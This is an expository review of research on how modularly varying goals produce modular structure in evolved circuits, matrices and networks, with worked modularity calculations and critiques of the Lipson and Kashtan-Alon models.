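# Why modularly varying goals select for modular structure: mechanisms and solvable models

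## Modules, fitness landscapes and the puzzle of modular evolution

In biology, modularity is the organisation of a living system into parts that work largely independently of one another. Animal bodies divide into organs and limbs, many proteins consist of domains that evolution has swapped between them, and the networks of reactions inside cells fall into clusters. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) reviews examples at every scale from single proteins to food webs. The online essay *Evolution of Modularity* describes some parts that still work after biologists move them, such as protein subunits fused to other proteins and receptor circuits exchanged to make bacteria follow a different chemical.

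Simulated evolution, by contrast, usually produces non-modular designs. In a typical simulation, a program keeps a population of candidate designs, such as logic circuits or small neural networks, changes them at random, scores each against a task and copies the best scorers into the next generation. When the task never changes, the evolved designs tend to work well, but their parts are too interconnected to separate into modules. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, describe this as the normal outcome across evolved neural networks, hardware and software. Even if the population starts from a modular design, evolution soon wires the modules together.

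So mutation and selection seem to produce modular networks in cells but tangled ones in computer simulations. In 2013, Clune, Mouret and Lipson wrote in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that biologists still did not agree on why modularity evolved. One possible explanation is that natural environments keep changing in a way that brings back old problems in new combinations. Simulations with goals that change this way often produce modules.

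### Modules, goals and subgoals

A module is a set of parts with many strong connections to each other and few to the rest of the system, like a clique of close friends in a large school. This definition concerns only structure, so a module need not do any identifiable job. Hintze and Adami (2007), in *Evolution of Complex Modular Biological Networks*, also require that a module's function be separable from those of other modules. A geneticist may use "module" simply to mean a group of genes that switch on together.

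A goal is the input-output behaviour that selection rewards at a given time. For a gut bacterium, one goal might be to make the enzymes that digest lactose when lactose is present and glucose, the better food, is absent. A subgoal is a part of a goal that a system can compute separately from the other parts. Here, detecting lactose and detecting glucose are separate subgoals, and the cell must also combine the two results.

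### Measuring modularity

Newman and Girvan introduced the usual measure in 2004, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. Take a network with $L$ links and divide its nodes into modules. Let $l_s$ be the number of links inside module $s$, and let $d_s$ be the sum of the degrees of its nodes, where a node's degree is its number of links. Then

$$Q = \sum_s \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \left( \frac{d_s}{2L} \right)^2 \right]$$

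The first term is the share of all links that fall inside module $s$. The second is the share expected to fall there if links were placed at random while every node kept its degree. If the second term were not subtracted, putting all nodes into one module would give the maximum score instead of 0.

Consider six nodes that form two triangles, with one extra link joining the triangles. There are 7 links. Each triangle contains 3 of them, and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, which sum to 7. So

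$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] = \frac{6}{7} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{5}{14} \approx 0.357$$

If the same network is instead divided into three pairs of nodes, one of them being the two nodes at the ends of the joining link, $Q$ falls to about 0.08. A network's modularity is the highest $Q$ that any division of its nodes achieves, which for this network is 0.357.

Newman and Girvan found values of $Q$ between about 0.3 and 0.7 in networks with strong community structure, which would put the triangles, at 0.357, near the bottom of the range. But raw values of $Q$ can mislead, because random networks can have high values too. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, by Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, considers random networks of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of a link. An arbitrary division into seven modules would put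 about 8 links inside each module. The best division typically puts about 36 inside each, which by their formula gives a $Q$ of nearly 0.5. These networks have no built-in modules, but there are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some division has a high $Q$ by chance. The effect is strongest in sparse networks. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) reviews proofs that the modularity of a random network shrinks roughly as one over the square root of its average degree.

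Hence the normalised modularity

$$Q_m = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\text{max}} - Q_{\text{rand}}}$$

where $Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average modularity of random networks whose nodes have the same degrees, and $Q_{\text{max}}$ is the highest value that any such network attains. Random networks then score about 0, and the most modular network possible scores 1.

The six-node example is small enough to work out completely. If two specified nodes have three links each and the other four have two, there are 54 ways to wire them without doubled links or links from a node to itself. The best $Q$ for each wiring averages 0.185 across the 54, and the highest is 0.357, which only the linked triangles reach. The triangles therefore have $Q_m = 1$, although their raw $Q$ looked mediocre. If the same nodes instead form a ring of six with one link across the middle, $Q$ drops to 0.122 and $Q_m$ to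 about −0.36, so the network is less modular than chance.

Normalising does not remove the measure's "resolution limit", a tendency to miss small modules in big networks, which McDiarmid and Skerman also describe. If the two linked triangles are disconnected from the rest of a network with 25 or more links in total, the division with the highest $Q$ always puts them in one module.

### Peaks, plateaus and distances

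A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible genotype. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Sewall Wright, who in 1932 pictured populations climbing hills in rugged terrain. With two genes that each come in two versions, the landscape has four points. Suppose ab has fitness 1.0, Ab and aB both have 0.9, and AB has 1.1.

In that landscape, ab is a local optimum because it is fitter than every genotype one mutation away. AB is fitter still, but reaching it one mutation at a time means passing through a genotype less fit than ab. If mutations are rare and selection is strong, a population at ab stays there. It is trapped because each mutation is harmful alone and helpful only when the other is present. Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the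 number of local optima*, note that any landscape with more than one peak must contain such a pair of mutations. They also find that sorting the interactions between genes into separate blocks slightly increases the number of peaks, compared with the same average amount of interaction spread evenly. So independent blocks don't by themselves make a landscape free of traps. For example, two blocks with two peaks each give four peaks overall. The advantage of blocks, if there is one, is that evolution can improve each without harming the others.

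Even without a fitness valley to cross, a population can get stuck on a fitness plateau, a connected set of structures with nearly equal fitness, along which selection moves the population slowly. Suppose an organism needs 10 units of some product and two genes make it between them. They can split production as 10 + 0, 9 + 1 or 5 + 5. If 5 + 5 uses slightly fewer resources, selection will eventually bring the population there, but the fitness differences are so small that this takes a very long time.

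According to *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* (1999), a mathematical study of both kinds of delay, populations escape along level paths orders of magnitude faster than they cross valleys. Both kinds can still slow the same search. Srivastava and colleagues cite simulations on Biomorphs, a model of two-dimensional developmental shapes, in which 68% of the evolutionary walks ended on a local peak and the other 32% were still wandering after a million steps. Changing the goal could help in either case, but by different mechanisms, since it could turn a peak into a slope or tilt a plateau.

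Mutational distance is the number of mutations that separate a solution to one goal from a solution to another. If 110010 solves one goal and 110011 solves the next, the distance is 1. A goal usually has many solutions, and some may be closer than others to the solutions of the next goal. Two organisms can therefore be equally fit under the current goal but need very different numbers of mutations to solve the next one.

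### Two reasons for tangles

Kashtan and colleagues give two reasons why evolution towards a goal that stays fixed throughout a run produces tangled designs. Tangled solutions are far more numerous than modular ones, and they are usually somewhat fitter. Either reason would be enough on its own.

If all working designs are equally fit, a population drifts among them and, in the long run, is modular about as often as working designs are. Modular designs are probably rare. Of the 6,435 ways to place 7 links among six labelled nodes, only 90 (1.4%) give two triangles and a joining link. For twelve nodes and 20 links, the share of networks with no link between two given groups of six is below one in a billion. These figures count all wirings, whereas the relevant share is among wirings that solve the goal, and that could be larger. Still, mutations that add links push the two-triangle network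 away from modularity, because the triangles are full and any new link must run between them.

Lorenz and colleagues discuss a model by Orkun Soyer in which signalling pathways that had to respond to two different signals evolved modules. These modules were hard to maintain because populations drifted to non-modular pathways of equal fitness.

If tangled designs are instead rare but slightly fitter, selection rather than drift erodes modularity. In a large population, a small advantage is enough for a tangled design to take over, provided that evolution can reach it. The advantage often comes from sharing parts. In one pair of example circuits from Kashtan and colleagues, the tangled circuit has 10 logic gates and the modular one has 11. If extra parts reduce fitness, the gate that keeps the modules separate puts the modular circuit at a disadvantage.

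An explanation of modularity has to account for both the fitness of modular designs and their number. Even if modular designs were as fit as tangled ones, they would still be outnumbered. And if a process such as gene duplication generated many modular designs, we would still have to explain why selection doesn't replace them with more compact ones.

### Modularly varying goals

This report examines the proposal that modularly varying goals (MVG) select for modular structure. These goals change over time but keep the same subgoals or, in matrix models, the same block structure. An epoch is the time between two changes, and its length is $E$.

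The standard example has four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, each either true or false. XOR ("exclusive or") is the operation that gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The goal alternates between

- (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)
- (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

Both goals contain the subgoals X XOR Y and Z XOR W, but one combines them with AND, which requires both to be true, and the other with OR, which requires at least one. A modular circuit would have one module for each XOR and a small third part to combine their outputs, and it could adapt to each switch between goals by changing only the third part. The simulations of the 2000s produced circuits of roughly this shape.

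Not every change of goal has this property. A switch from (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W) to (X XOR Z) AND (Y XOR W) keeps the same operations but changes which inputs are paired, so modules that compute the old subgoals become useless.

Four inputs have 16 possible combinations. Both XORs are true in 4 of them and both are false in another 4, and in these 8 the correct answer is the same under the two standard goals. In the remaining 8, exactly one XOR is true and the correct answers are opposite. A circuit that is perfect for one goal therefore gets only 8 of 16 right immediately after a switch to the other. A circuit that ignores its inputs can do better. Always answering "false" is right 12 times out of 16 under the AND goal, and always answering "true" does equally well under the OR goal.

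### What "selected" can mean

The claim that changing goals select for modularity can mean several things, and the literature does not use its labels consistently. Much of the confusion concerns evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce useful heritable variation quickly. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, a paper from Kashtan's group, classes selection for evolvability as a direct advantage of modularity, while Clune and colleagues call it indirect selection. It seems safer to set the labels aside and ask what is supposed to be fitter than what.

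The simplest possibility is that the modular structure itself has higher time-averaged fitness: its fitness averaged over all the goals it meets, weighted by the time spent under each. If a population spends a fraction $p_i$ of its time under goal $i$, this is

$$\bar{F} = \sum_i p_i F_i$$

If two goals each apply half of the time, a structure that scores 0.9 under both has an average score of 0.9, while one that scores 1.0 under one goal and 0.6 under the other has an average of 0.8. Kashtan and colleagues use this average for goals that alternate very fast. In their linear model, where one structure can satisfy both goals at once, a modular structure maximises the average.

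In the XOR example, no circuit can satisfy both goals. A circuit that is perfect for one goal, whether modular or not, gets 16 answers right under that goal and 8 under the other, an average of 12. If fitness is the share of right answers, modular circuits therefore have no advantage in time-averaged fitness, and a penalty for each gate would favour the compact non-modular circuit. Modules in this example must arise through some other mechanism.

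Modularly varying goals might select for modularity by favouring lineages that adapt faster. Two circuits might both solve the AND goal, with one a single mutation away from solving the OR goal and the other six mutations away. While the goal stays the same, neither has an advantage. After the switch, descendants of the first circuit find the new solution much sooner and can take over the population before the others catch up. Selection then favours short mutational distance between solutions, and modularity spreads to the extent that modular circuits have it. Lorenz and colleagues hold a view of this type, that a changing environment selects for adaptable structures and modular ones adapt most efficiently. The weakness of this explanation is that a mutation that makes a circuit more modular brings no benefit until the goal next changes, and the mutation may be lost before then.

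Alternatively, modularity may be a by-product of selection on something else, of mutation or of growth, without being favoured itself. Ricard Solé and Pau Fernández grew networks by copying nodes and altering the copies' links, and modules appeared without selection. Lorenz and colleagues object that most of the proteins that regulate genes in the bacterium *E. coli* seem to have come from other organisms rather than from duplication, and that such models do not explain why modules persist. Clune and colleagues' own proposal is also a by-product account in this sense, since selection in their simulations acts on performance and on the cost of connections, and modules arise as a result.

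The length of the epoch helps identify which of these mechanisms is at work in a given model. An advantage in time-averaged fitness should persist even when goals switch too fast for any lineage to adapt in between. Faster adaptation can help only if epochs are long enough for some lineage to reach the new solution but short enough for the head start to matter. If modularity is a by-product of growth or of connection costs, it should appear even when the goal never changes.

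## 1996–2004: The first linear model of modularity in a changing environment

By the mid-1990s biologists had a good idea of why modularity would be useful, and Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg set out the argument in 1996. They started from the genotype-phenotype map, the rules by which genetic differences produce differences in traits. One gene often affects several traits, a phenomenon geneticists call pleiotropy. In a modular map, each gene mostly affects traits that serve the same function.

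Suppose a mutation strengthens an animal's legs. If the same gene also shapes the jaw, the mutation may spoil the bite, and selection may remove it even though the animal runs better. If the gene affects only the legs, nothing offsets the improvement. Separating genes into independent groups also reduces the number of variants to try, and the reduction grows with the number of parts. Twenty genes with two versions each have 1,048,576 combinations. If they fall into four independent groups of five, each group has only 32, so trying 128 variants is enough to find the best version of all four.

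Wagner and Altenberg also proposed that the map itself evolves, through mutations that change how genes interact and through the creation of new genes. They reviewed several population-genetic models of how a modular map might originate. Lipson, Pollack and Suh (2002) still saw no quantitative model of how modularity first emerges, and they built a very simple one in *On the Origin of Modular Variation*.

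### The matrix model

In the model, an organism is a matrix $A$ that turns environmental conditions into traits. The environment is a list $\mathbf{e}$ of $n$ variables, each either +1 or −1, and the organism's traits form a second list $\mathbf{p}$:

$$\mathbf{p} = A\mathbf{e}, \qquad p_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\, e_j$$

The element $a_{ij}$ gives the effect of environmental variable $j$ on trait $i$. It can be −1, 0 or +1, where 0 means no effect. Row $i$ contains the effects of all the variables on trait $i$, and column $j$ contains the effects of variable $j$ on all the traits. Lipson and colleagues used eight variables and eight traits, so each organism's matrix has 64 elements.

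A third list, $\mathbf{f}$, gives the ideal value of each trait, again +1 or −1. Fitness is higher the closer $\mathbf{p}$ is to $\mathbf{f}$. Mutation changes the elements of $A$, and a third of the random new values are zeros, the same share as in the starting population. Whenever the environment changes, one element of $\mathbf{e}$ switches sign. The goal at any time is to produce $\mathbf{f}$ from the current $\mathbf{e}$.

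Lipson and colleagues measured modularity by how far the matrix separates into blocks, using the number of zeros as a proxy. If selection did not affect the zeros, a third of the elements would be zero, so a higher share counts as a sign of modularity.

With two variables and two traits, we can check every case by hand. Let $\mathbf{e} = (1, 1)$ and $\mathbf{f} = (1, -1)$, and compare

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

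Both matrices give exactly the right traits. In $D$, each trait depends on its own variable, so the matrix has two separate modules. In $C$, both traits depend only on the first variable. If the first variable switches to −1, $D$ gives (−1, −1), which has only the first trait wrong and takes one mutation to repair. $C$ gives (−1, 1), which has both traits wrong and takes two.

Over many changes, both matrices average one wrong trait per change. The modular design does better when the first variable switches, but when the second switches, $D$ again gets one trait wrong while $C$ is unaffected.

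The example also shows a weakness in counting zeros. Of the 81 possible 2×2 matrices, four solve this goal. All four have exactly two zeros, but only two keep the traits separate.

In the full simulations, Lipson and colleagues found that the proportion of zeros exceeded a third when the environment changed rapidly. They reported that the amount of modular separation was "logarithmically proportional" to the rate of variation, which means that each doubling of the rate adds the same amount of separation. They predicted that modular architectures would appear where environments change fast, and suggested that engineers who evolve their designs should vary the criteria to get modules.

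They attributed this to delayed selection for adaptability. If zeros uncouple the traits, evolution can adjust each one separately, so the lineage adapts faster after a change. Wagner and Altenberg had argued that modularity is useful, and this explanation makes that usefulness the cause of modularity.

### A direct advantage for zeros

Gardner and Zuidema (2003) replied the next year in *Is Evolvability Involved in the Origin of Modular Variation?*, praising the formalism but rejecting the conclusion. Their main objection was that the "correlate of modularity is itself under selection". A matrix with many zeros tends to be fitter immediately, whether or not it adapts faster later.

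Take a row with $k$ nonzero elements. In a random environment, each of these adds +1 or −1 to the trait with equal chance, so the trait's value is where a random walk of $k$ steps ends:

$$P(p_i = x) = \binom{k}{(k-x)/2}\, \frac{1}{2^{k}}$$

for every $x$ between $-k$ and $k$ that is even when $k$ is even and odd when $k$ is odd. A longer walk tends to end further from 0, but the ideal value is always +1 or −1. With eight variables, the average gap between the trait and its ideal value is 2.46 when the row has no zeros. It falls to 2.19 with two zeros, 1.88 with four, 1.50 with six and 1 with eight.

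The result for the whole matrix is simpler still if we use squared distance. A sum of $k$ random signs has variance $k$, and the ideal value adds 1. If $k_i$ is the number of nonzero elements in row $i$ and $K$ is the number in the whole matrix, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{f} \rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (k_i + 1) = n + K$$

Replacing any nonzero element with a zero lowers the expected squared distance by 1. A random 8×8 matrix has 42.7 nonzero elements on average, so its expected squared distance averages 50.7. An all-zero matrix gives 8, the lowest possible value. It has the most zeros possible but contains no modules, because nothing in it is connected to anything else.

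This calculation assumes that the matrix has had no chance to adapt to the current environment. A matrix that has adapted does better. Suppose each trait depends on its own variable and all eight traits are right. After one unrepaired change, the squared distance is 4, still less than the empty matrix's 8. After changes in two different variables, both matrices are at 8, and after three the empty matrix is closer. Very fast change therefore favours organisms that don't respond to the environment at all.

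Gardner and Zuidema also tested the objection by simulation. They recreated the original algorithm with Lipson's help and then switched mutation off. A population of 50 matrices evolved for 20 generations, with 400 repeats at each of five rates of environmental change. Without mutation, a lineage can become more or less common but cannot adapt, so selection cannot favor evolvability. The proportion of zeros in the matrices still rose above a third at every rate of change.

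| Setting (dt/dE) | Mean share of zeros | Runs above one third, of 400 | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.359 | 268 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2 | 0.353 | 243 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 0.349 | 233 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 0.353 | 250 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 0.350 | 228 | 2.9 × 10⁻³ |

The label dt/dE seems to mean time per change, which would make setting 1 the fastest. The effects are small, between 1.0 and 1.6 extra zeros in a 64-element matrix, partly because selection could only choose among the 50 matrices present at the start.

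### Whether separation could speed up adaptation

Gardner and Zuidema had a second objection, which seems to me to be the more interesting one.

Each trait comes from its own row of the matrix, so a mutation in one row never changes another trait. In Wagner and Altenberg's terms, no mutation in this model is pleiotropic. Evolution can therefore adjust each trait separately, however many zeros the matrix has.

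A definition that Lipson himself proposed in 2004 supports this. Lipson, in *Principles of Modularity, Regularity, and Hierarchy for Scalable Systems*, suggested finding modules from the second derivatives of fitness with respect to pairs of parameters. If the effect of changing one parameter depends on the value of another, the two belong together. Suppose fitness in the 2002 model is minus the squared distance to the target, and treat the matrix elements as continuous. Then

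$$\frac{\partial^2 W}{\partial a_{ij}\, \partial a_{kl}} = \begin{cases} -2\, e_j e_l & \text{if } i = k \\ 0 & \text{if } i \neq k \end{cases}$$

where $W$ is fitness. Elements in the same row interact, and elements in different rows do not. The values of $A$ don't appear in the result at all, so by this measure a full matrix and a sparse one are equally modular, with one module per row.

The formalism can test the evolvability hypothesis if $\mathbf{e}$ is the genotype and $A$ describes how genes affect traits. Gardner and Zuidema point to this second interpretation, which Lipson and colleagues had also suggested. A mutation in the first gene then changes one trait under matrix $D$ and both traits under matrix $C$, so zeros do limit pleiotropy. Simulations in which both $\mathbf{e}$ and $A$ can evolve while the ideal traits fluctuate could show whether selection favours matrices like $D$.

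### How far the objection succeeds

The objection to the measure is correct. A surplus of zeros cannot show that selection favours adaptability, because zeros bring an immediate benefit, and in the simulation without mutation this benefit was enough to produce a surplus. The count of zeros also does not distinguish $D$ from $C$.

It is less clear that the immediate benefit explains all of the original result. In the mutation-free runs, the share of zeros is highest at setting 1 but shows no steady trend after that, let alone a logarithmic one. Those runs were short and could not generate new matrices, so they are weak evidence of what happens over a long run with mutation.

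The immediate benefit of zeros would plausibly grow with the rate of environmental change. For a given environment, 1,016 of the 6,561 possible rows of eight elements produce exactly the right trait. Only 8 of these 1,016 rows have a single nonzero element, and on average 35% of the elements in the 1,016 rows are zeros, compared with a third across all possible rows. The 1,016 rows are equally fit while the environment stays the same, so extra zeros bring no further benefit once a population produces the right trait. When the environment changes often, the population usually doesn't produce the right trait, and zeros keep helping. Zeros would then become more common as change speeds up, even without selection for adaptability.

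Gardner and Zuidema conclude that evolvability "can be neither a cause nor an outcome" of the extra zeros. Their argument does not support a conclusion this strong. When a variable changes, every trait connected to it moves 2 away from its ideal value, and each of these traits takes one mutation to repair. The mutational distance to the next solution is therefore the number of nonzero elements in that variable's column. This number averages about 5.2 across all the matrices that solve the 8×8 goal, but only 1 across those with a single nonzero element in each row. Sparse matrices need fewer repairs, which could give their lineages an early advantage.

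Dense rows partly make up for this by being easier to repair. If a row has seven nonzero elements, flipping the sign of any one of four or five of them will restore the trait, while a row with one nonzero element has only one such repair. Sparse matrices may still adapt faster overall, but that would be because fewer of their traits go wrong, not because their traits have become independent.

Gardner and Zuidema suggest that selection might favour modularity for a related reason. If every trait depends on its own variable, a change in one variable affects only one trait, so modular matrices may keep their fitness steadier. In the 2×2 example, however, $D$ gets one trait wrong at every change, while $C$ gets two wrong at half of the changes and none at the others. If fitness falls in proportion to distance, $C$ loses 1.41 on average and $D$ loses 2. $D$ has the advantage only if two wrong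 traits are more than twice as bad as one, or if large swings in fitness harm a lineage in the long run. Selection for robustness favours having few connections, but it does not reliably favour separate modules.

Lipson did not cite or answer the criticism in his 2004 paper. He wrote that a formal understanding of how and why modular structures emerge and persist was still lacking. He also advised researchers to avoid test problems with a built-in reward for modularity, so that modules emerge from the search itself. According to Gardner and Zuidema, the 2002 model had a built-in reward for zeros, which it also used to detect modularity.

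Lipson's paper keeps the idea of a delayed benefit. Integrated designs often perform better because information, energy and materials can pass directly between their parts, which Lipson suggests justifies them in the short term. Modular designs are more useful over longer periods, when adaptation matters more. His example is a carburettor, which a manufacturer can replace with a newer type without changing the rest of the engine. This is a reasonable account of why engineers like modules, but natural selection cannot plan for future changes as engineers can.

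### Selection for stability

In the same year, Variano, McCoy and Lipson selected networks for stable dynamics, so that small disturbances would die away, and reported that modules evolved. They also found that modularity helped networks stay stable when random changes altered their structure. The proposed benefit of modularity is immediate, so the explanation does not depend on faster adaptation in the future.

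The usual way to study this kind of stability is to write the disturbance at node $i$ as $x_i$ and let it change according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j J_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $J_{ij}$ is the effect of node $j$ on node $i$. The disturbance dies away if every eigenvalue of the matrix $J$ has a negative real part. If even one has a positive real part, some disturbances grow.

Pan and Sinha, in *Modular networks emerge from multiconstraint optimization*, dispute the idea that modularity generally makes networks stable. They divided random networks of 256 nodes and 3,840 links into modules joined by single links, keeping the average number of links per node the same. The networks became less stable as the number of modules increased. A network of nearly separate modules is only as stable as its least stable module, and having more modules makes it more likely that at least one is unstable.

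Pan and Sinha found the opposite for networks built around hubs. In a star, where every node connects only to a central hub, the largest eigenvalue grows roughly as the square root of the number of nodes. With links of strength 1 and a self-damping term of −1 at each node, a star of 64 nodes has a largest eigenvalue of about 6.9. Splitting it into four separate stars of 16 nodes lowers this to about 2.9, and they treat the effect of a few links between the hubs as negligible. Disturbances still grow, but much more slowly. Whether modules stabilise a network therefore depends on the rest of its structure.

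Pan and Sinha also warn that adaptation may simply favour networks with fewer and fewer links, until each "module" is an isolated node. The matrix model has the same problem, because its zero count is highest when no connections remain.

### Random change and modular change

Later simulations also cast doubt on the prediction that fast-changing environments produce modules. Hintze and Adami evolved simulated metabolic networks in both constant and changing environments. The two groups were similarly modular while the networks were small, but as the networks grew, those in changing environments were significantly less modular most of the time. They suggest that the result may depend on the type of network and on how the environment changes.

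Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, who worked with goals that share subgoals, later judged that random environmental change did not seem sufficient to produce modularity. The matrix model gives one reason to expect this. Its environment changes one variable at a time, but nothing in the goals links particular variables to particular traits. In the 2×2 case, each trait can depend on either variable, and all four combinations solve the goal equally well. Such changes can favour matrices with few connections, but they do not favour keeping any particular set of connections together as a module.

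## 2005–2007: Reuse of modules and escape from local optima

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon used goals that tied particular variables to particular traits, which the changing environment in the matrix model did not do. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), they evolved logic circuits towards the AND and OR goals from the first section, which share the subgoals X XOR Y and Z XOR W.

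The circuits consisted only of NAND gates. A NAND gate has two inputs and outputs false only when both are true, and enough of them together can compute any logical function. The goal stayed fixed in some runs and switched every 20 generations in others.

Under switching goals, all 50 runs found a circuit that made no errors, compared with 36 of 50 under a fixed goal. If switching made no difference, all 14 failures would fall in the fixed-goal group by chance about once in 47,000 times. The circuits were also much more modular under switching goals, with a normalised modularity of 0.54 compared with 0.12 under a fixed goal. The evolved solutions to the two goals differed by only two connections. After each switch the population recovered in about five generations, so it had a perfect circuit for roughly three-quarters of every epoch.

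### How a circuit reuses its modules

The usual explanation is that lineages reuse modules. Kashtan later wrote in a doctoral thesis that, over time, lineages store the shared subgoals in their genomes and evolve a module for each, which makes it much easier to rewire when the environment changes. In the circuit example, lineages keep both XOR modules and rewire only the final part.

We can build such a circuit by hand and see where the two connections come from. Let $a$ be the output of the X–Y module and $b$ the output of the Z–W module. The final part for the AND goal needs two gates:

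$$P = a \text{ NAND } b, \qquad \text{output} = P \text{ NAND } P$$

For the OR goal it needs three:

$$P = a \text{ NAND } a, \qquad R = b \text{ NAND } b, \qquad \text{output} = P \text{ NAND } R$$

Suppose the AND circuit already contains gate $R$ but doesn't use it. Two changes then turn it into the OR circuit. One input of $P$ moves from $b$ to $a$, and one input of the output gate moves from $P$ to $R$.

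The two changes can occur in either order. The first makes the output equal to $a$ or to $b$, which raises the score from 8 correct answers out of 16 to 12, and the second raises it to 16. Changing back from OR to AND also takes the score from 8 to 12 to 16. There is no fitness valley between the two solutions, so selection can favour each mutation as soon as it appears, and a recovery in five generations is unsurprising.

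### Is reuse a cause?

This explains why the evolved circuits are good at switching between goals, but not why they evolved. A circuit must contain XOR modules before it can reuse them, and selection scores only its final output, not the modules.

Comparing the fitness of some unfinished circuits under the two goals gives part of an answer. Fitness is again the share of correct answers.

| What the circuit computes | Correct under AND | Correct under OR | Average |
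|---|---|---|---|
| Always false | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Always true | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| True in two of the four cases where both XORs are true, otherwise false | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| X XOR Y alone | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| The complete AND goal | 16 | 8 | 12 |

If the goal is always AND, a circuit that computes only X XOR Y scores no better than one that always outputs false. A circuit that recognises one of the four input combinations whose correct output is true scores 13, one that recognises two scores 14, and so on up to 16. Evolution can therefore solve the fixed goal one combination at a time, without ever producing an XOR as a separate part.

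When the goals alternate, those special cases are worth much less. The circuit that scores 14 under AND drops to 6 under OR, while the one that computes X XOR Y stays at 12. No fixed circuit can average more than 12. Among circuits that read only two of the four inputs, only those that compute X XOR Y or Z XOR W reach that average. Alternation thus rewards solving a subgoal before the rest of the circuit exists.

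However, the averages are exact only when goals switch too fast for lineages to adapt between switches. In an epoch of 20 generations, a circuit with two special cases could outcompete one with a single XOR, at least until the next switch. Which one wins in practice depends on how quickly each arises by mutation, which the table doesn't show.

Once a circuit has both XORs, alternation also helps to preserve them. If a mutation makes one module always output true, or always output false, the circuit loses 4 of its 16 correct answers under either goal. Selection therefore protects the modules under both goals, while the best wiring for the final part changes each time the goal switches.

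None of this guarantees that the two modules stay separate, because an extra wire between them may do no harm until the goal changes. A full explanation based on reuse must therefore also include a reason why selection favours short mutational distance, a question that later work on evolvability took up.

### What a modular circuit costs

The first section gave two reasons for tangled designs, that they outnumber modular ones and that they are slightly fitter. It illustrated the second with an example from Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, in which a tangled circuit has 10 gates and a modular one has 11. Counting gates shows that this size penalty for modular designs is less general than the example suggests.

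An XOR takes four NAND gates. A modular circuit for the AND goal therefore needs 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 gates, and one for the OR goal needs 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. Under the AND goal, a modular circuit can have the same number of gates as the tangled circuit in the example.

It is also possible to build a tangled AND circuit of the same size. X XOR Y is true when at least one of X and Y is true but not both. The circuit can use this as follows:

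- Check that X and Y are not both true, and that Z and W are not both true (one gate each).
- Combine the two checks with AND (two gates).
- Require also that X or Y is true (three gates).
- Require also that Z or W is true (three gates).

This makes 10 gates again, and because every NAND gate has two inputs, both circuits have 20 input connections. Penalizing gates or wires would therefore not separate them. But the tangled circuit mixes information from both pairs of inputs from the second step onwards. If we treat the inputs and gates as nodes, the raw modularity $Q$ is about 0.48 for the modular circuit and 0.35 for the tangled one.

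The two circuits differ in their distance from the OR goal. The modular circuit needs an eleventh gate and two rewired connections. The shortest conversion of the tangled circuit that is easy to find by hand also adds an eleventh gate, but it rewires six connections and moves the output to the new gate. A shorter one may exist.

So, at least under the AND goal, the modular circuit seems to need its one extra gate to be ready to switch goals rather than to be modular. A modular circuit that can switch with two rewired connections must carry the spare gate $R$, which is useless while the goal is AND. If selection penalises every gate and the goal never changes, $R$ should disappear first, and the remaining 10-gate circuit could still be modular.

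Counting by hand can't rule out a tangled circuit smaller than the modular designs, with nine gates for the AND goal or ten for the OR goal. The example does show that having modules does not necessarily require one extra gate.

The remaining explanation is that tangled solutions are more numerous. If fixed-goal evolution simply ends at whichever working circuits are most common, their modularity should be not far above the random level. The measured value of 0.12 fits this explanation, but it also fits a small efficiency advantage for tangled circuits, so it isn't enough to distinguish between the two.

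The speed at which modules disappear under a fixed goal could help. If a tangled variant has a fitness advantage $s$ in a population of $N$, it needs roughly

$$t \approx \frac{\ln N}{s}$$

generations to grow from a single copy to a large share of the population. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $s = 0.05$, this is about 140 generations. A variant with no advantage usually dies out by chance, and one that does take over typically needs a number of generations of the order of $N$. But many different neutral variants can arise, so a high mutation rate can also erase modules quickly.

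Both reasons are therefore compatible with the observation that evolution soon wires modules together under a fixed goal. A more informative comparison would start with the same modular circuits and measure how fast their modules decay with and without a penalty for size. If the modules decay just as fast without the penalty, sheer numbers are enough to explain the decay, but if they decay much faster with it, the penalty matters too.

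### Escape from peaks and plateaus

Reuse happens after a lineage has found the subgoals, so it does not by itself explain why changing goals helped the population find a perfect circuit in the first place. Of the 50 fixed-goal runs, 14 failed, even though those populations could spend the whole run on one problem.

Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, studied this directly. They measured how many generations an initially random population needed to reach a given goal, and defined the speedup as

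$$S = \frac{T_{\text{fixed}}}{T_{\text{varying}}}$$

where each $T$ is the median time to a perfect solution. They found the largest speedups under modularly varying goals, and the speedup grew with the difficulty of the goal. For the hardest logic-circuit goals it was 95, with an uncertainty of 45. At that rate, a search that takes 95,000 generations under a fixed goal would take about 1,000.

The speedup increased approximately as a power of the time needed under a fixed goal:

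$$S \propto T_{\text{fixed}}^{\,\alpha} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad T_{\text{varying}} \propto T_{\text{fixed}}^{\,1-\alpha}$$

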